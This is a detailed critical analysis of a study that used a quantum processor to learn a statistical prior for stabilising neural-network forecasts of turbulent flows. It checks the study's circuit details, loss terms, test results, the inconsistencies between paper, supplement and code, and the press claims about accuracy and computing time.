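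If the final Garnet runs used the coarser 256-bin histogram, the circuit's 240 angles replaced 255 free numbers, since the 256 shares must add up to 1. The circuit would then be only slightly more compact than the histogram.

L-BFGS gave the most stable training on the hardware, while the emulated runs for the two simpler systems used Adam. This is a little surprising, because L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the loss by comparing successive slopes, and noise easily distorts those comparisons. However, the published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser. One panel of the team's figure shows poor results with Adam and COBYLA, and the other shows better results with L-BFGS combined with M3, so some of the improvement may have come from M3. The comparison of the chips has partly the same problem, because the team describes the move to Garnet and the coarser histogram as a joint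 remedy.

The team also discarded measurement rounds in which an unusually large share of the strings were all 0s or all 1s, which can happen when the qubits briefly lose their state or the control signals drift. They averaged the remaining histograms over repeated trials. Rejecting obvious malfunctions is reasonable, but Wang and colleagues give neither the threshold nor the number of rounds they rejected, and a strict threshold could make the hardware look steadier than it was. They do report that the MMD varied by less than 5 per cent across five runs with different random starting points.

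In another test, the team reduced the number of shots from 20,000 to 8,000. This makes the random error in each count about 1.6 times as large, yet Wang and colleagues found that it changed the final forecasting model's performance by less than 5 per cent, so the method could use fewer shots. The result also suggests that the forecasting model doesn't depend on the fine detail of the Q-Prior. If so, the quantum processor has less opportunity to contribute something that a simpler source couldn't.

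### Where the descriptions disagree

The published paper, the preprint's supplement and the public code describe the generator in ways that don't fully match. Some of the differences are probably slips, but others affect what the processor calculated.

Wang and colleagues give different figures for the number of training rounds. The published figure is 50, which one part of the supplement repeats, but another part gives 400 to 500 "across all simulations and experiments". The README of their code repository, UCL-CCS/QIML on GitHub, includes an example command for the channel-flow generator with 500 rounds. The most natural explanation is that the team used 50 rounds on Garnet and several hundred on the emulator, though "all simulations and experiments" covers both.

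The main Garnet results almost certainly came from ten qubits, although the team also tested 15-qubit layouts on IQM's hardware. In the methods section of the published paper, Wang and colleagues say that they used ten qubits on the hardware, numbered 1 to 10. In the results section, they describe the channel-flow generator as having 15 qubits and 240 angles. But in the supplement, they list about 300 angles for the 15-qubit circuit on the emulator and about 240 for the ten-qubit circuit on Garnet. The results section therefore seems to combine the qubits of one circuit with the angles of the other.

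The published methods section also mentions only Rx rotations, whereas the supplement lists Ry, Rz and Rx. The supplement's version is more likely, because with one rotation per qubit in each layer, ten qubits would need 24 layers, three times the stated maximum, to reach 240 angles. The methods section may mention only Rx because the chip's basic operations include rx but not the other two.

The supplement also contains an impossible count. The team writes that a batch of shots typically gives 8,000 to 20,000 distinct outcomes, but ten qubits have only 1,024 possible outcomes. Even with 15 qubits, 20,000 shots would give at most about 15,000 distinct outcomes on average. The reported numbers make more sense as totals of shots.

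#### Places or speeds

Wang and colleagues describe what each string represents in two different ways. In the published methods section, they assign each string to a place in the flow and train its probability to match the fluid's speed there, as in the two-qubit example. They describe the same procedure in one section of the supplement, but in another they sort the velocities into a histogram, so that each string stands for a range of speeds.

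The two methods produce different targets from the same flow. In the example, the speeds at the four places were 1, 4, 4 and 1. If the strings represent places, the target is 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which shows where the fluid is fast. If they represent the speeds 1, 2, 3 and 4, the target is 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, because half of the places have speed 1 and half have speed 4. This target shows how often each speed occurs but not where. The two-qubit circuit can also produce it, with φ = −90°.

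Only the second is a distribution of velocities in the usual sense, and so part of the invariant measure. The first is a map of average speeds rescaled to add up to 1, so doubling every speed would leave it unchanged. The difference also matters for the Q-Prior's purpose, because a forecast that stayed fixed at the average speeds would match the map perfectly, while a histogram of speeds could at least show that the fastest and slowest moments were missing.

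Several details suggest that the Q-Prior is a distribution of speeds. Wang and colleagues describe the penalty in the forecasting model as a comparison between the Q-Prior and the distribution of predicted velocities. The classical model they built as a rival to the generator learned a distribution of single velocity values, and they say the two had the same target. Their README lists Q-Prior files for the two simpler systems with "pdf" in their names, which probably stands for "probability density function".

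The grid sizes also suggest that the strings represent speeds rather than places. Matching strings to places one to one requires as many strings as places. Ten qubits give 1,024 strings and 15 give 32,768, but the channel-flow slices have 64 × 64 = 4,096 points for the forecasting model and 192 × 192 = 36,864 in the original data. A separate reduction to 32 × 32 points would fit ten qubits, and the training script for the channel-flow generator does load a file called "reduced_data". The strings in the Q-Prior that the forecasting model used still probably represent speeds, although the published definition clearly refers to places. The public training scripts are the best place to check how the team built the target.

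#### One generator or 595

The published account of the method describes one generator that learns from many snapshots. But when Wang and colleagues calculate how much storage the method saves, they count 595 generators for the channel flow, one per snapshot, and 1,200 for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky system, one per simulated trajectory.

A distribution from one snapshot describes the flow at one moment, not its long-run behaviour. An average over all 595 snapshots would approximate the long-run statistics much better, so the team may have trained the generators separately and combined their outputs. The storage calculation uses the emulator's 15-qubit circuit, which suggests that the 595 generators were trained on the emulator. Training 595 generators on Garnet, with one circuit per round for 50 rounds, would have required 595 million shots instead of 1 million.

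According to the code's README, the script that trains the channel-flow forecasting model loads a single Q-Prior file named "Q-Prior_iqm_0-9_32768.npy". In the filename, "iqm" indicates the hardware, and "0-9" probably means qubits 1 to 10, since software usually counts from zero. So the forecasting model appears to have used one combined Q-Prior, however many generators produced it.

The last number in the file name, 32,768, equals 2¹⁵, the number of possible strings from 15 qubits. It matches neither the 1,024 strings from ten qubits nor the 256 bins of the coarser histogram. The team may have stretched the Garnet histogram to match the size of the emulated one, or 32,768 may be a number of samples. A sample count that high would conflict with the statement that all the results used 20,000 shots, unless the samples came from several runs. The raw counts from Garnet, with the angles used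 at each round, would settle this and show whether an emulator had tuned the circuit first.

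## What the forecast tests found

In all three tests, the classical predictor's forecasts matched the simulated system more closely when the team trained it with a Q-Prior. The difference was largest for the channel flow, where the forecast became almost static without a Q-Prior. This was also the only test that used a Q-Prior from a quantum processor. Wang and colleagues report percentage improvements only for the two simpler systems, for which they trained the circuit on an emulator.

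### The classical predictor

The predictor is a Koopman model, a type of neural network based on the fact that a nonlinear system can follow a linear rule if one describes it with the right quantities. Suppose that a system consists of two numbers, a and b. At each step, a becomes 0.9a and b becomes 0.5b + a². The square makes this rule nonlinear. But if c = a² counts as a third quantity, the rule becomes

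a → 0.9a

b → 0.5b + c

c → 0.81c

Each new value is now a sum of fixed multiples of the old values, so multiplying by a single matrix computes the step. A turbulent flow generally has no short list of quantities that behaves this way exactly, so the network has to learn one that does so approximately.

The network has three parts. An encoder φ turns the current state u into a list of numbers z, a matrix K moves that list forward by one step, and a decoder ψ turns the result back into a state:

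z(t) = φ(u(t)), z(t+1) = K z(t), û(t+1) = ψ(z(t+1))

The hat on û marks a prediction. In the supplement to their preprint, Wang and colleagues describe the version for the two fluid flows, whose encoder compresses the 64 × 64 = 4,096 velocities in a snapshot into 512 numbers. The whole network has about 4.5 million adjustable parameters, compared with fewer than 300 in the quantum circuit. A 512 × 512 matrix accounts for about 6 per cent of the network's parameters, so most of the parameters it learns are in the encoder and decoder.

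The team also pushes K towards being unitary. Multiplying a list by a unitary K would leave the list's overall length unchanged. Small departures from this compound over a long rollout. After 1,000 steps, a component that shrank by 1 per cent at each step would be 0.004 per cent of its original size, and one that grew by 1 per cent at each step would be about 21,000 times as large.

This constraint applies only to the middle of the network. In a rollout, the model decodes each prediction into a velocity field and re-encodes that field for the next step, so the encoder and decoder can still gradually weaken the fluctuations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preserving length inside the network doesn't guarantee the right statistics in the predicted flow, so they add the Q-Prior.

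### The training loss

The Q-Prior enters through the loss, the score that training tries to minimise:

L = L_recon + L_unitary + λ_KL L_KL + λ_MMD L_MMD

| Term | Formula | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| L_recon | ‖û(t+1) − u(t+1)‖² | Errors in the predicted velocities |
| L_unitary | ‖KᵀK − I‖² | A matrix that changes the length of the list |
| L_KL | D_KL(q̂ ‖ p) | Predicted velocities that the Q-Prior treats as rare |
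| L_MMD | MMD between q̂ and p | Other differences between the two distributions |

Here p is the fixed Q-Prior, and q̂ is the distribution of velocities in the predicted fields. The weights λ_KL and λ_MMD set the strength of the two Q-Prior terms, and Wang and colleagues chose them empirically. They also used an MMD score to train the quantum generator. The model without a Q-Prior has the same architecture and was also trained for 500 rounds, but with only the first two terms. After training, the network makes its forecasts without the Q-Prior.

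Prediction error alone tends to favour forecasts that are too smooth, for the same reason that the frozen forecast scored better in the logistic map example. This smoothing towards the average is slight in a single step but accumulates over a rollout. If each step removed 1 per cent of the fluctuations, only 37 per cent would remain after 100 steps, and almost nothing after 1,000.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence makes such smoothing more costly. It compares two distributions bin by bin:

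D_KL(q̂ ‖ p) = Σ q̂(x) ln(q̂(x) / p(x))

For example, suppose that the Q-Prior gives slow, medium and fast fluid the shares 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Four possible forecasts would score as follows:

| Forecast | Slow | Medium | Fast | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the Q-Prior | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Slightly too narrow | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Too wide | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
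| All medium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the second row, the sum is 0.15 ln(0.15/0.25) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.25), or −0.077 + 0.236 − 0.077.

If the KL divergence took p first and q̂ second, it would be infinite for the last forecast, because that forecast contains none of the slow or fast fluid that the Q-Prior includes. In the order the team uses, the divergence stays finite when a forecast leaves out those velocities. This may help explain why, as Wang and colleagues report in the supplement, training with the KL term alone often settled on a smooth, average-looking field with too little variation. They added the MMD term to correct this.

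The hardware test, which used the channel flow, also included a "peak" term as guidance, which compares the fullest bins of the two histograms. The other two tests did not use this term.

If the strings in the Q-Prior stand for velocities, as they probably do, neither distribution records where each velocity occurs or what happens from one step to the next, so the penalty doesn't account for either of these. A forecast that repeated one real snapshot forever would have nearly the right mix of velocities and receive little penalty. The Q-Prior can discourage a blurred field, but it doesn't directly require the flow to keep moving.

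The penalty may also be too weak to stop gradual smoothing. For a bell-shaped distribution, narrowing the spread by 1 per cent gives a KL divergence of only about 0.0001. Forecasts improved with the extra terms in the tests, but this explanation of why is partly conjecture.

### Channel flow with and without a Q-Prior

For the channel flow, the team ran 1,000-step rollouts with three versions of the predictor. One had no Q-Prior, one had a Q-Prior from a 15-qubit circuit on the emulator, and one had a Q-Prior from the ten-qubit circuit on Garnet. Wang and colleagues compare the results with the simulation in four ways, and the supplement adds two more:

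| Comparison with the simulation | No Q-Prior | Emulator Q-Prior | Garnet Q-Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of average velocity | Small-scale noise, smooth gradients missing | Close match | Close match |
| Energy at each scale of motion | Wrong at small scales | Closer at all scales | Closer at all scales |
| Turbulent kinetic energy | Near zero | Structure restored | Structure restored |
| Average velocity by distance from the wall | Good match | Good match | Good match |
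| Map of velocity errors | Peaks above 10% | Mostly below 4% | Lower still, no figure given |
| Distribution of velocities | Main peak misplaced and the wrong height | Almost perfect match | Peak too low and slightly displaced |

The clearest result is for turbulent kinetic energy, which measures how strongly the velocity at each point fluctuates around its average over time. A forecast that stops changing has none. This energy was close to zero everywhere in the forecast made without a Q-Prior, while forecasts made with either Q-Prior showed strong fluctuations near the edges of the channel, as in the simulation.

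A frozen field would also explain the noise in the average-velocity map, because any error in the pattern stays in the same place and survives averaging over 1,000 steps. In a moving flow, small fluctuations would largely cancel.

By contrast, the average velocity at each distance from the wall hardly distinguishes the models. All three reproduced the expected curve, in which velocity rises with the logarithm of distance over part of the channel. A forecast that freezes near the average flow can also reproduce this curve.

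Without the Q-Prior, the classical AI's forecast kept a realistic average profile and did not grow without limit, but it lost the turbulence. IQM's claim that the AI "failed entirely" on this test therefore needs some qualification, as does the statement in the published paper's abstract that its predictions became unstable. Losing the turbulence is still a serious failure for the intended use. Engineers could use the model to supply realistic incoming flow for a larger simulation, and a static field would be a poor substitute.

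The evidence for recovery is mostly visual. Wang and colleagues show maps and curves but don't report figures such as the percentage of the true kinetic energy each forecast recovered. The maps' normalised colour scale makes patterns easy to compare but is a poor substitute for that percentage. The published snapshots from the Garnet version cover only steps 10 to 100, so readers have to judge the rest of the 1,000-step rollout from its statistics.

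The forecast showed almost no fluctuation without a Q-Prior, but a recognisable pattern with either of the two Q-Priors. This large difference is good evidence that the added terms changed the forecast. It is weaker evidence for the quantum circuit itself, because the version without a Q-Prior had no statistical guidance. A classical estimate of the same velocity distribution might have been enough to produce the pattern.

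### Garnet compared with the emulator

The supplement compares the Garnet and emulator versions in two ways, with opposite results. On the map of velocity errors, Wang and colleagues report that the Garnet version had smaller and more evenly spread errors, which they interpret as better generalisation and stability. On the distribution of velocities, the emulator version matched the simulation almost perfectly, while the Garnet version's main peak was too low and slightly out of place. The Garnet version's distribution was still much closer to the simulation than that of the version without a Q-Prior.

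These results can both be correct. An error map shows whether the forecast has the right velocity in each place, while a histogram shows only whether it has the right overall mix of velocities, so a forecast can improve on one and get worse on the other.

A lower peak is what random hardware errors would tend to produce, because they pull the output towards an even spread, as in the earlier two-qubit example. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-regularized training of quantum circuit Born machines under a finite shot budget*, use a simple model of the effect:

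noisy distribution = (1 − γ) × ideal distribution + γ × uniform distribution

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the error rate and the number of gates.

In the same study, Ngo and colleagues suggest why noise might sometimes help. A generator can overfit, copying accidental features of its training samples as well as the real pattern, and noise blurs both. They prove a limit on the gap between a generator's performance on its training samples and on the true distribution. Under their noise model, the main part of that limit shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. Too much noise pulls the output towards uniform randomness, so an intermediate level can work best. In simulations with up to 12 qubits, they found that no fixed amount of error correction by post-processing worked well in every setting.

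This probably doesn't explain the Garnet error map. The theory concerns how well a generator learns a distribution, and the Garnet version reproduced the distribution less well. Overfitting also requires scarce data. The channel dataset contains 595 snapshots of 192 × 192 points, or about 22 million values for each component of velocity. Spread over 256 bins, that is about 86,000 values per bin, which leaves little chance variation for a generator to copy. Overfitting would be more plausible if a generator learned a histogram of 32,768 bins from one snapshot, with about one value per bin, but a coarser histogram would then smooth out the chance variation without any hardware noise.

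The comparison can't separate noise from the other differences between the two versions:

| | Emulator version | Garnet version |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 15 | 10 |
| Adjustable angles | About 300, or 240 in some places | About 240 |
| Possible strings | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| Histogram | Up to 32,768 bins | Probably 256 bins |
| Hardware errors | None | Gate, readout and decay errors |
| Corrections | None needed | M3, averaging and rejected rounds |

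Wider histogram bins alone could lower and shift a narrow peak, because each bin averages over a larger range of velocities. The optimiser may have differed too. Each version also required its own training run of the classical predictor, and different random starting weights can lead to somewhat different results.

To isolate the effect of noise, the team would need to train the same ten-qubit circuit on the emulator, with the same bins, optimiser and number of shots as on Garnet. It could then add simulated errors in stages and train several predictors with each resulting Q-Prior. The test with 8,000 shots doesn't isolate this effect, because fewer shots increase the random scatter in the histogram but don't consistently make it more even, as gate errors do.

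The results show that the method tolerated the errors in this particular Q-Prior. This is plausible because the Q-Prior is only one influence on training. The prediction error is still calculated from clean simulation data, so it can counteract some of the flaws in the target distribution.

Other quantum forecasting methods are less protected from noise. *Optimal training of finitely-sampled quantum reservoir computers for forecasting of chaotic dynamics* (2024) describes one that feeds the measured outputs of a quantum circuit directly into the forecasting model. In a test on a turbulent shear flow with an IBM processor, hardware noise significantly increased the training error beyond the effect of limited shots. Removing noise from the outputs improved the fit. In QIML, noisy measurements can distort the training target, but they can't disturb a forecast while it is running.

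### The two tests with emulated circuits

The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky system, the rippling line, was the easiest test. The team forecast 500 steps with and without a Q-Prior from an emulated ten-qubit circuit. Without the Q-Prior, the striped pattern drifted, the forecast contained too many extreme values, and the largest ripples had too much energy. Adding it brought all three closer to the simulation. Wang and colleagues report that the mean squared error over the first 100 steps fell by 17.25% ± 5.25%, and the error in the energy spectrum by 29.36% ± 9.01%. The error for extreme values, those above 4 or below −4, fell by a factor of nearly 100.

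The improvement in the extremes is the easiest to connect to the Q-Prior, because the penalty discourages wrong distributions, including those with too many extreme values. The reduced drift is harder to explain. Sliding a pattern along a line with joined ends moves the values without changing their distribution. If the Q-Prior records values but not their positions, the slide doesn't affect the penalty. The penalty may have indirectly improved the one-step predictions, or the two networks may have drifted by different amounts because of chance differences in training.

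The Q-Prior gave smaller gains on Kolmogorov flow, the fluid on a wrap-around square. The team again used ten emulated qubits and ran the forecast for 1,000 steps. The version with the Q-Prior preserved the striped flow better and reproduced the correlation between earlier and later velocities more accurately. The mean squared error over the first 100 steps fell by 6.57% ± 3.68%, and the spectrum error fell by 14.16%. Both versions predicted too wide a spread of velocities and too low a central peak, though these errors were smaller with the Q-Prior.

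A given percentage fall in mean squared error corresponds to a smaller fall in the typical size of an error, because squaring exaggerates the change. The last column of this table takes the square root:

| Test | Measure | Fall in mean squared error | Fall in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | First 100 steps | 17.25% ± 5.25% | 9% |
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | Energy spectrum | 29.36% ± 9.01% | 16% |
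| Kolmogorov flow | First 100 steps | 6.57% ± 3.68% | 3% |
| Kolmogorov flow | First 100 steps, velocities between −2 and 2 | 10.39% ± 4.23% | 5% |
| Kolmogorov flow | Energy spectrum | 14.16% | 7% |
| Channel flow, either Q-Prior | Any | Not given | Not given |

The results for the first 100 steps measure short-range accuracy, but the main purpose of QIML is long-range stability. For Kolmogorov flow, the team states that the Lyapunov time is 500 steps, so 100 steps is a fifth of it. However, the time labels on one of the team's figures imply a Lyapunov time of 100 steps. The evidence for better long forecasts comes mainly from the spectra, velocity distributions and maps.

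Wang and colleagues describe the 17.25 per cent improvement in two ways, so it isn't entirely clear what it measures. In the results section, they define it as a reduction in the error of the predicted fields, which is measured by comparing velocities point by point. In the abstract, they call it an improvement in "predictive distribution accuracy", which suggests a comparison of histograms. The breakdown by size of velocity would fit either reading. The difference matters for judging the forecasts because a network could improve its histogram by 17 per cent without predicting individual velocities any better.

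### Where "around a fifth" comes from

IQM says that the method improved predictive accuracy "by around a fifth compared to classical AI". The article gives no calculation, but the closest match in the published paper is 17.25 per cent, a little over a sixth. That figure comes from the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky test, with a circuit that ran on an emulator, and is the better of the two results for the first 100 steps. The other, for Kolmogorov flow, is about a fifteenth.

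The published paper gives no percentage improvement for the channel flow, with either the emulator or Garnet. IQM's article turns to the channel flow right after giving the figure of "around a fifth", so a reader could easily mistake that figure for the improvement from a 20-qubit processor. The closest the paper comes to such a figure is in its supplement, which describes error maps with peaks above 10 per cent without a Q-Prior and errors mostly below 4 per cent with the emulator. Dividing one by the other would not give a valid improvement, because the first is a peak and the second is a typical range. For Garnet, Wang and colleagues say only that the errors were even smaller.

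The paper's most precise accuracy figures and its only use of a quantum processor come from different experiments. The paper doesn't report a percentage change in error for the hardware test, but that doesn't mean the test failed. When a forecast has become static, a map of its kinetic energy may be more informative than that percentage.

### Repeats and test data

The number of repeats is a larger problem for the forecasts than for the quantum generator. The team trained the generator from five random starting points and ran three independent simulations of the channel flow, but it reports no comparable repeats for the classical predictor. That predictor has millions of parameters, and small differences in training could strongly affect its behaviour over 1,000 steps.

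The paper doesn't specify whether the ± figures for the two simpler systems describe the variation between forecasts from different starting states or between separately trained networks. This matters most for the 6.57% ± 3.68% improvement. If 3.68 is the standard error, the improvement is 1.8 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. On the same assumption, the 17.25% ± 5.25% improvement would be much more secure.

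The team may also have evaluated some forecasts on the same data it used to choose its settings. Researchers normally use validation data to make choices such as the weights λ_KL and λ_MMD, and keep the test data for the final comparison. Wang and colleagues say in several places that they used test data, but the captions for the 1,000-step Kolmogorov comparison and the channel-flow results refer to validation data. The captions may be loosely worded, but if they are accurate, the comparison would favour the version with the Q-Prior because it has extra weights to adjust.

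The paper reports errors along a 1,000-step rollout on one validation trajectory, but the supplement describes Kolmogorov trajectories of only 320 snapshots each. For the channel flow, a tenth of the 595 snapshots is only about 60. The team may have joined several trajectories or used longer records than the supplement describes. A direct comparison over time requires a matching true state at every step, although long-run averages do not.

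All three systems are simulated, so the tests measure how well the predictor reproduces a numerical solver's output. The team checked its channel simulation against a more detailed published one but did not compare the forecasts with measurements of a real fluid. The hardware evidence comes from only one type of flow, at one flow condition, sampled on one plane.

In the June 2026 follow-up, Wang and colleagues extend the method to ERA5, a global record of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. They report that their predictor again tended to collapse towards a static average and that a Q-Prior limited this collapse. This version used joint statistics of two locations as well as single locations, so it does not directly repeat the April experiment. The channel flow in the follow-up contained detectable structure up to the eighth order, meaning relationships among as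 many as eight quantities. However, most of the improvement in prediction across the two systems came from low-order statistics.

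## What would take weeks on a classical computer

A full simulation of a complex system, such as a large turbulent flow, can take weeks on a classical computer. An ordinary laptop, however, can emulate the ten-qubit circuit in QIML's quantum step and could probably finish training it in minutes.

In UCL's press release, Coveney said that predicting a complex system with a full simulation "might take weeks", while an AI model is faster but less reliable over long forecasts. Both methods run on classical computers. The comparison shows why a better AI model would be useful, but "weeks" refers to the full simulation, not to the time a classical computer would need to replace the quantum processor.

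Coveney did not claim elsewhere that the quantum step was faster. When the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre asked him why he spoke of a quantum advantage, he called it "a representational and memory advantage". Popular accounts can still give the impression that the quantum step was faster. Highfield writes that quantum computers can solve in moments certain problems that would take classical machines millennia, but he is describing quantum computers in general, and no ten-qubit circuit poses such a problem.

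Wang and colleagues compared QIML's forecasts with those of other neural networks. They used data from a conventional solver as the correct answer, so no forecast could have been more accurate than the solver by that measure. They write in the published abstract that their forecasts "outperform leading partial differential equation solvers", which could be mistaken for a claim that QIML beat full simulation.

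### Why turbulence is slow to simulate

A turbulent flow contains large eddies that break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until the smallest are so small that the fluid's viscosity smooths them out. A full simulation has to cover the largest eddies with cells small enough to capture the smallest. The Reynolds number indicates how far apart these sizes are:

Re = UL/ν

Here U is a typical speed, L is the size of the largest eddies, and ν is the viscosity divided by the density. A flow that is fast, large or low in ν has a high Reynolds number and a wide range of eddy sizes.

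Kolmogorov, after whom the team's second test flow is named, worked out how wide. The large eddies pass on energy at a rate of about U³/L per kilogram of fluid. Viscosity can absorb energy at that rate only in eddies of about the size

η ≈ (ν³L/U³)^(1/4)

Dividing L by η gives Re^(3/4). The number of cells the simulation needs along each side is roughly proportional to this ratio, so the total for a three-dimensional grid is proportional to Re^(9/4).

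Smaller cells also require shorter time steps. In most solvers, the fluid must not cross more than about one cell in a single step, or the calculation becomes inaccurate or unstable. Covering the same period therefore takes a number of steps proportional to Re^(3/4). Multiplying the cells by the steps gives total work proportional to Re³:

| Increase in Reynolds number | Increase in cells | Increase in time steps | Increase in total work |
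|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.8 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 10 times | 178 times | 5.6 times | 1,000 times |
| 100 times | 31,600 times | 32 times | 1,000,000 times |

This is the standard estimate for turbulence far from any surface. Near a wall, the amount of computation needed can rise even faster, because the smallest motions there shrink more quickly as the Reynolds number grows.

The length of the run matters too, because the long-run statistics of a flow are averages over many independent moments. The random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of moments, so halving the error takes a run four times as long. Adding processors helps only partly. They can divide the cells between them, but each time step needs the result of the one before, so they can't work on different periods of the same run at once.

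In IQM's article, Xiao Xue said that the most accurate simulation of blood flow can take up to 24 hours on the fastest supercomputer available, which is far too slow to help a patient who is having a stroke. Much of the computing time comes from the branching shape of the vessels and the fine grid needed to follow it. The Reynolds number isn't the main reason, since it reaches only several thousand even in the body's largest artery.

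Xue's 24 hours and Coveney's weeks are compatible, because a job that takes an entire supercomputer a day would take about three weeks on a twentieth of it, and few research groups ever get the whole machine. The blood-flow figure is also for a problem the team hopes to work on, and none of the three published tests involved blood.

### The simulation behind the channel-flow data

The simulation that produced the team's training data was much smaller than either of those. In the supplement to their preprint, Wang and colleagues describe a channel of 1,024 × 192 × 192 cells, with the long side along the flow and solid walls at the top and bottom. They give its friction Reynolds number as 180, equivalent to an ordinary Reynolds number of 3,250.

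The friction Reynolds number uses half the channel's height for L and the friction velocity for U. The friction velocity is calculated from the drag on the walls and is much lower than the speed of the fluid. A value of 180 means that half the channel's height is 180 times the viscous length, which sets the scale of the thinnest motions beside a wall. With 96 cells in that half-height, each cell is about 1.9 viscous lengths across.

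The team used the lattice Boltzmann method, which doesn't solve the usual equations for velocity and pressure directly. Each cell instead stores a set of numbers f_i, which represent the amounts of fluid moving in different directions. The matrix in the supplement has 19 columns, one for each of 18 directions and one for fluid at rest. In its simplest form, the rule for one time step is

f_i(x + c_i, t + 1) = f_i(x, t) − [f_i(x, t) − f_i^eq(x, t)]/τ + F_i

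The term in square brackets represents collisions, which push the 19 numbers towards a local equilibrium f^eq. The constant τ sets how quickly this happens and so determines the viscosity. F_i is the force that drives the fluid along the channel. Each number then moves to the neighbouring cell in its own direction, c_i. Adding up the 19 numbers in a cell gives the density there, and multiplying each by its direction before adding gives the momentum.

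This was technically a large eddy simulation, which leaves out the smallest eddies and imitates their effect with extra viscosity. The formula adds 0.01 × (cell width)² × (rate of shear), which comes to only about 3.5 per cent of the fluid's real viscosity at the wall, where the average shear is strongest. "Full simulation" is still a fair description because the grid was fine enough to capture nearly all of the motion by itself.

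The simulation began with still fluid and a solid block in the channel to stir it up. The team ran it for 50 domain-through times, where one domain-through time is how long the fluid takes to travel the length of the channel. They then removed the block and ran the simulation for another 50 so that the turbulence could settle into its natural state. After that, they recorded slices halfway along the channel for a further 100 turnover times, where one turnover time is roughly how long a large eddy lasts. They ran three independent simulations this way.

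### How long the simulation probably took

Wang and colleagues don't report how long these runs took or what hardware they used, but the size of the grid allows an estimate. The speed of a lattice Boltzmann program usually depends on how fast the processor can move numbers in and out of memory. The calculation below is for an NVIDIA A100, the graphics processor on which the team trained its neural networks:

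| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 37.7 million | Reported grid |
| Data moved per cell in each step | 304 bytes | 19 numbers of 8 bytes, each read once and written once |
| Memory speed | About 2 trillion bytes per second | Manufacturer's specification |
| Cells updated per second | About 3 billion | Assumes slightly under half of the theoretical limit |
| Time steps per second | About 80 | Cells updated per second ÷ cells |
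| Time steps in one run | About 2.8 million | Assumes a top speed of 0.1 cells per step |
| Time for one run | About 10 hours | Steps ÷ steps per second |

The number of steps is the least certain part of the estimate. The method is accurate only when the fluid moves much less than one cell per step, and 0.1 cells per step is a common choice. At that speed, the fluid takes about 10,000 steps to cross the 1,024 cells, so the 100 crossings before recording take about 1 million. A turnover time, usually defined as half the channel's height divided by the friction velocity, is about 17,000 steps, so 100 of them add about 1.7 million.

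The supplement also mentions "800 timesteps", but this can't be the length of the run. In 800 steps, fluid moving at 0.1 cells per step would cover only 80 cells, less than a tenth of the channel. The figure may be the interval between recorded slices. If so, recording 595 slices would take about 476,000 steps, and the whole run would take about 5 hours instead of 10. If the team instead chose half the assumed speed, the 10-hour estimate would double to about 20 hours.

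All three simulations would therefore take between 15 and 60 hours on one graphics processor, with a central estimate of 30 hours, well short of weeks. On three processors at once, they could finish overnight. A laptop with a memory speed of 100 billion bytes per second, a twentieth of the A100's, would need about eight days for each run and more than three weeks for all three.

A moderately harder flow would take weeks even on good hardware. If the Reynolds number were ten times as high, at 32,500, then by the standard scaling the grid would grow to 6.7 billion cells and the work would increase a thousandfold, to about 10,000 hours on one processor. The simulation would also need about 2 terabytes of memory, which would require at least 26 processors with 80 gigabytes each. If they shared the work perfectly, one run would take about 16 days.

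Coveney's figure of "weeks" is reasonable for a demanding simulation on a modest share of a supercomputer, but too high for the channel flow on which the team tested the quantum processor.

### How long the quantum processor took

Wang and colleagues list QIML's quantum runtime as "< 11 h (one-time)" in a supplementary table of computing resources. They don't specify whether this covers one generator or several, or whether it includes queue time for IQM's cloud service.

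A rough calculation suggests what could fit into 11 hours. The gates themselves take microseconds, but before each new shot the chip has to return every qubit to 0. The simplest way is to wait for the qubits to decay. On Garnet the typical decay time is 39 microseconds, and waiting about eight times as long, 0.3 milliseconds, leaves almost no qubit in state 1. At that rate, the possible training schedules would take:

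| Schedule | Shots | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 rounds with one circuit each | 1 million | 5 minutes |
| 50 rounds with 480 circuits each, to measure every slope | 480 million | 40 hours |
| 595 generators, each with 50 rounds of one circuit | 595 million | 50 hours |

Only the first schedule fits within the reported limit. An active reset, which measures each qubit and flips it if necessary, could shorten the other two enough to fit. But the simplest explanation is that the team trained one generator, or a few, on Garnet, and that most of the 11 hours went to compiling circuits, exchanging data and waiting. This would also be consistent with the team's code, which loads a single Q-Prior file for the channel flow.

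The cloud service's starting price in 2024 was $0.50 per second. At that rate, 5 minutes of processor time would cost $150 and 11 hours almost $20,000.

The same table contains the phrase "Days to weeks", which could be a second source of the confusion about classical computing time. It refers to two other uses of quantum computers:

| Method | Task | Qubits | Quantum runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| QIML | Learning the Q-Prior | Up to 15 | Under 11 hours |
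| Variational quantum eigensolver | Finding the lowest energy of a molecule | 10–50 | Days to weeks |
| Quantum embedding | Treating part of a large molecule more accurately | 20–50 | Days to weeks |
| Random circuit sampling | Benchmarking a quantum processor | 53 | Seconds |

These are all times on quantum hardware. The two chemistry methods take so long mainly because each evaluation needs at least 100,000 shots and has to be repeated many times. Wang and colleagues caution that the table shows the scale of the resources and doesn't rank the methods, since the tasks are so different. The table includes no estimate of how long a classical computer would take to do the work of the QIML circuit.

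### The same step on a laptop

An emulator stores all the circuit's amplitudes and updates them for every gate. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, each a 16-byte complex number, so the full quantum state takes up about 16 kilobytes. Even if the team had used all 20 of Garnet's qubits, the roughly one million amplitudes would have taken up 17 megabytes.

The calculation is also short. The ten-qubit circuit has about 312 gates, and each gate changes at most 1,024 amplitudes, so a run takes about 320,000 updates. At a cautious 100 million updates per second, a laptop would run the circuit in about 3 milliseconds. Measuring the slope for every angle the same way as on hardware takes 480 runs, or 1.5 seconds. Fifty rounds of training would take a little over a minute.

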